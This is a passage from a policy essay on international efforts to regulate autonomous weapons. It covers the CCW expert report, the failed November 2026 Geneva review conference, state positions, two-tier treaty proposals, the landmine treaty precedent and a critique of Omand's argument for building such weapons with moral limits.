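Other countries' forces make the contrast he draws less clear. Israel developed the Harpy, and the United States has no ban on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and makes senior officials review many new systems, but it exempts some human-supervised defences. Ukraine officially keeps people in charge of choosing human targets, despite the reported test near Bakhmut.

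### A convention that any member can block

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which bind only the countries that join them. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people. States adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers in war, and 111 countries had joined by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

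The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian, reports that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. This is slightly overstated, because the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, but they have not banned a type of weapon since blinding lasers.

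According to the United Nations (2025), the parties assigned an expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), came with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes the main points. Countries should:

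- keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation
- make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible
- guard against biased data and against people trusting the machine too much

The report also restates the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Omand could accept nearly all of this, since the limits resemble the ones he wants commanders to set, and "responsible human command" is close to his "meaningful human authority".

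Russia and the United States could also accept the final text, partly because the experts had left out the hardest rules. In August, an ICRC (2026) working paper drew attention to four paragraphs of prohibitions that were still in a July draft. By November, the ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support but was missing from the final text.

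The report's definition also has a gap. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. That sensibly excludes a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has selected. But in Zaporizhzhia, Russian operators reportedly chose the filling station and the software chose what to hit there, so Russia could argue that the Molniya was not an autonomous weapon.

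Castellanos-Jankiewicz points to a further weakness in the report, which covers human control before and during a mission. Once jamming cuts the link to the drone, only what people did before launch can still have an effect. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Support for a treaty was growing. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put its own count at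 98.

The main proposals differed over what to write and how fast. Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares them with the decision the conference took:

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
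| Compromise in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that countries could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, a point close to Omand's own.

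In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of how the talks failed. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every working part of that proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and few delegates seemed to know what that meant.

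The majority then made concessions through the night. The protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

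The official result is a two-year drafting exercise. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the final document, the expert group will write an instrument on how the law of war applies to these weapons and consider whether that law needs developing. In 2028 it will recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group must agree on its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too. The document doesn't list which countries objected to what, but it records that the parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure.

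Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. They had a point, since the experts previously had only to assemble elements of an instrument and must now write it. But the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and it is hard to see why Moscow would accept in 2028 what it refused in 2026.

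### How the main governments line up

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country can block its resolutions. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the convention's parties to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The 2026 text asked for more than the 2023 one, which may partly explain the change in the American vote. These resolutions are not binding.

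Britain has long argued that existing law is sufficient. France and Germany joined an Irish-led statement of 22 October in which 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The warship in Omand's example could be British or French, and the French government evidently thinks it can defend its ships and still negotiate a treaty.

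In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. But China counted a weapon as unacceptable only if it had several extreme features at once, such as being impossible to stop after launch and able to change its own behaviour beyond what people expected. Almost no army would want to buy such a weapon, so China would give up very little by agreeing to the ban.

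### A ban or a two-tier treaty

Omand writes that he doesn't see "a realistic possibility of an international treaty to ban autonomous weapons systems". If he means a ban that binds Russia, the conference in November is strong evidence for his view. But most governments that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, rather than a total ban. This approach was already common in 2022, when every proposal in the expert group except Russia's combined prohibitions with other rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022).

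In the ICRC's version, the first tier would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons designed to attack people. All others would be legal within limits. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes confining them to targets that are military by nature. A tank or a missile battery would qualify, but a bridge or a filling station would not, because it becomes a military objective only when someone uses it as one. Phalanx would remain legal, while the drone in Zaporizhzhia would break the rules even if it navigated perfectly.

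Omand doesn't discuss the two-tier approach in his essay, but his proposal would fit well in the second tier. States could require every permitted weapon to have built-in limits on targets, time and place, to hold fire when it detects people beyond those limits, and to keep a log. This would also help with the problem Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises, because a moral code can still restrain the weapon after jamming cuts the link.

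Omand would probably dislike the ICRC's first tier, however, because much of his moral code is meant for the attacks that the ICRC wants to prohibit. A drone that may not attack people does not need to determine whether someone is a fighter, and one limited to attacking tanks in open country seldom has to weigh civilian deaths. He could support a two-tier treaty with a narrower first tier, covering only weapons that commanders can't predict or confine.

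Any such treaty would be hard to police. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update may make a remotely controlled drone autonomous, and two drones that look identical may be programmed with different rules. An army could load the approved moral code for an inspection and remove it afterwards. Compliance would be somewhat easier to check after an attack, because investigators may be able to examine the wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but a country that meant to cheat would encrypt its drones' computers. Rules about what drones may attack and where would be easier to check than rules about an AI model's weights.

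### What happened to the landmine treaty

Campaigners often cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in response to pessimism like Omand's. It followed a similar failure in 1995 and 1996, when the parties to the same UN convention could agree only to tighten their rules on mines. Canada therefore invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and they finished within a year. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not join.

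The treaty achieved a lot without them. Its members destroyed over 55 million stored mines, and open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The annual Landmine Monitor recorded over 9,000 casualties from mines and explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed to this decline. The United States, although not a member, hardly used such mines for two decades after 1991.

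Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a vast scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the Russian threat. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Recorded casualties had climbed back above 6,000 in 2024.

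Omand can fairly cite these departures. The countries most exposed to Russia decided that they could not continue to go without a weapon Russia was using, which is very close to his argument about autonomous weapons. But about 160 countries, including Britain and France, remain in the treaty, which had reduced the use of mines for a generation before the departures began.

The comparison also favours a two-tier treaty over a total ban. The landmine treaty barred its members from using anti-personnel mines that go off when someone steps on them, even in a marked field on a threatened border. A two-tier treaty would let Finland keep automatic air defences and anti-tank drones, so it would have less reason to leave. Finland would still have to give up useful weapons if the first tier included every drone that attacks infantry.

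Governments could write such a treaty without Russia's consent. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days. Løvold thinks states that want rules on AI weapons must now go outside the convention. A treaty made this way is realistic, but it would not bind Russia, and Omand's dilemma is about facing Russian weapons.

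### Omand's dilemma and the replies to it

Put as an argument, the dilemma runs:

1. Rival states have weapons that attack without human approval, and no treaty will take these away.
2. Forces without similar weapons would be in much greater danger when fighting those states.
3. Governments should not expose their forces to that danger if they can lawfully avoid it.
4. So European governments should build such weapons.
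5. Weapons without moral limits would be unacceptable, so governments should build the limits in.

The second premise has the least support in Omand's essay. A country can defend against a weapon without owning a copy of it. A ship facing a drone swarm needs automatic defences, which most treaty proposals would allow. Owning a drone that can choose people to attack would not protect the ship.

A soldier might make a serious argument for some autonomy in attack: shooting down drones is a losing strategy if the enemy can keep launching them, so someone has to destroy the launchers and stop the crews, possibly despite heavy jamming. Yet armies in Ukraine have found other ways round jamming, notably drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Cables snag and limit range, so autonomy probably has an advantage in longer strikes, as well as where pilots are scarce. The size of that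 advantage is unclear, and the reported test near Bakhmut achieved only what piloted drones do every day.

Another objection is that each side's weapons become the other side's reason to build more. A simple game shows the logic. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is ours:

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We refrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We build | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

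Each side gains a point by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had refrained. Omand considers only the right-hand column, where the rival has already built. His answer is correct there, but the case for a treaty is that states could agree to refrain and reach the top left corner together.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If both sides valued mutual restraint at 5, neither would gain by building alone, and each would only need to trust that the other was refraining. That trust is hard to come by when weapons are hidden in software. States also tend to overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built rapidly to catch up. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that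 the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. This tendency to overestimate rivals is a reason to check Omand's unsupported claim about China.

The arms-race objection is weak in Russia's case. Russia is developing autonomous drones because it is fighting a war in which jamming is constant, and British restraint would not change that. The objection is stronger for the United States and China, which are preparing for a possible war. They can agree on narrow limits, as they did in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

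The final objection is that the moral code could put an army at a disadvantage. Checking a strike against a few rules takes a computer almost no time, but a drone that holds fire when in doubt will sometimes let a real enemy escape, and a rival's drone may fire in the same situation. An army under pressure would be tempted to lower the level of certainty the code requires or switch the code off, much as Israel loosened its casualty limits after the October 2023 attack.

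Omand's argument for building autonomous weapons also seems to count against his moral code. If soldiers' safety is a sufficient reason to build the weapons because Russia has them, it seems to be a reason to remove the code when Russian drones have none. His best reply is to point to the word "lawfully" in the third premise. The duty to spare civilians still applies when an enemy ignores it, and armies already accept some danger to obey it. But this reply also weakens his case against a treaty. If Britain should obey the Geneva Conventions while fighting an enemy that breaks them, Russia's refusal to sign a treaty is not enough to show that Britain shouldn't sign one.
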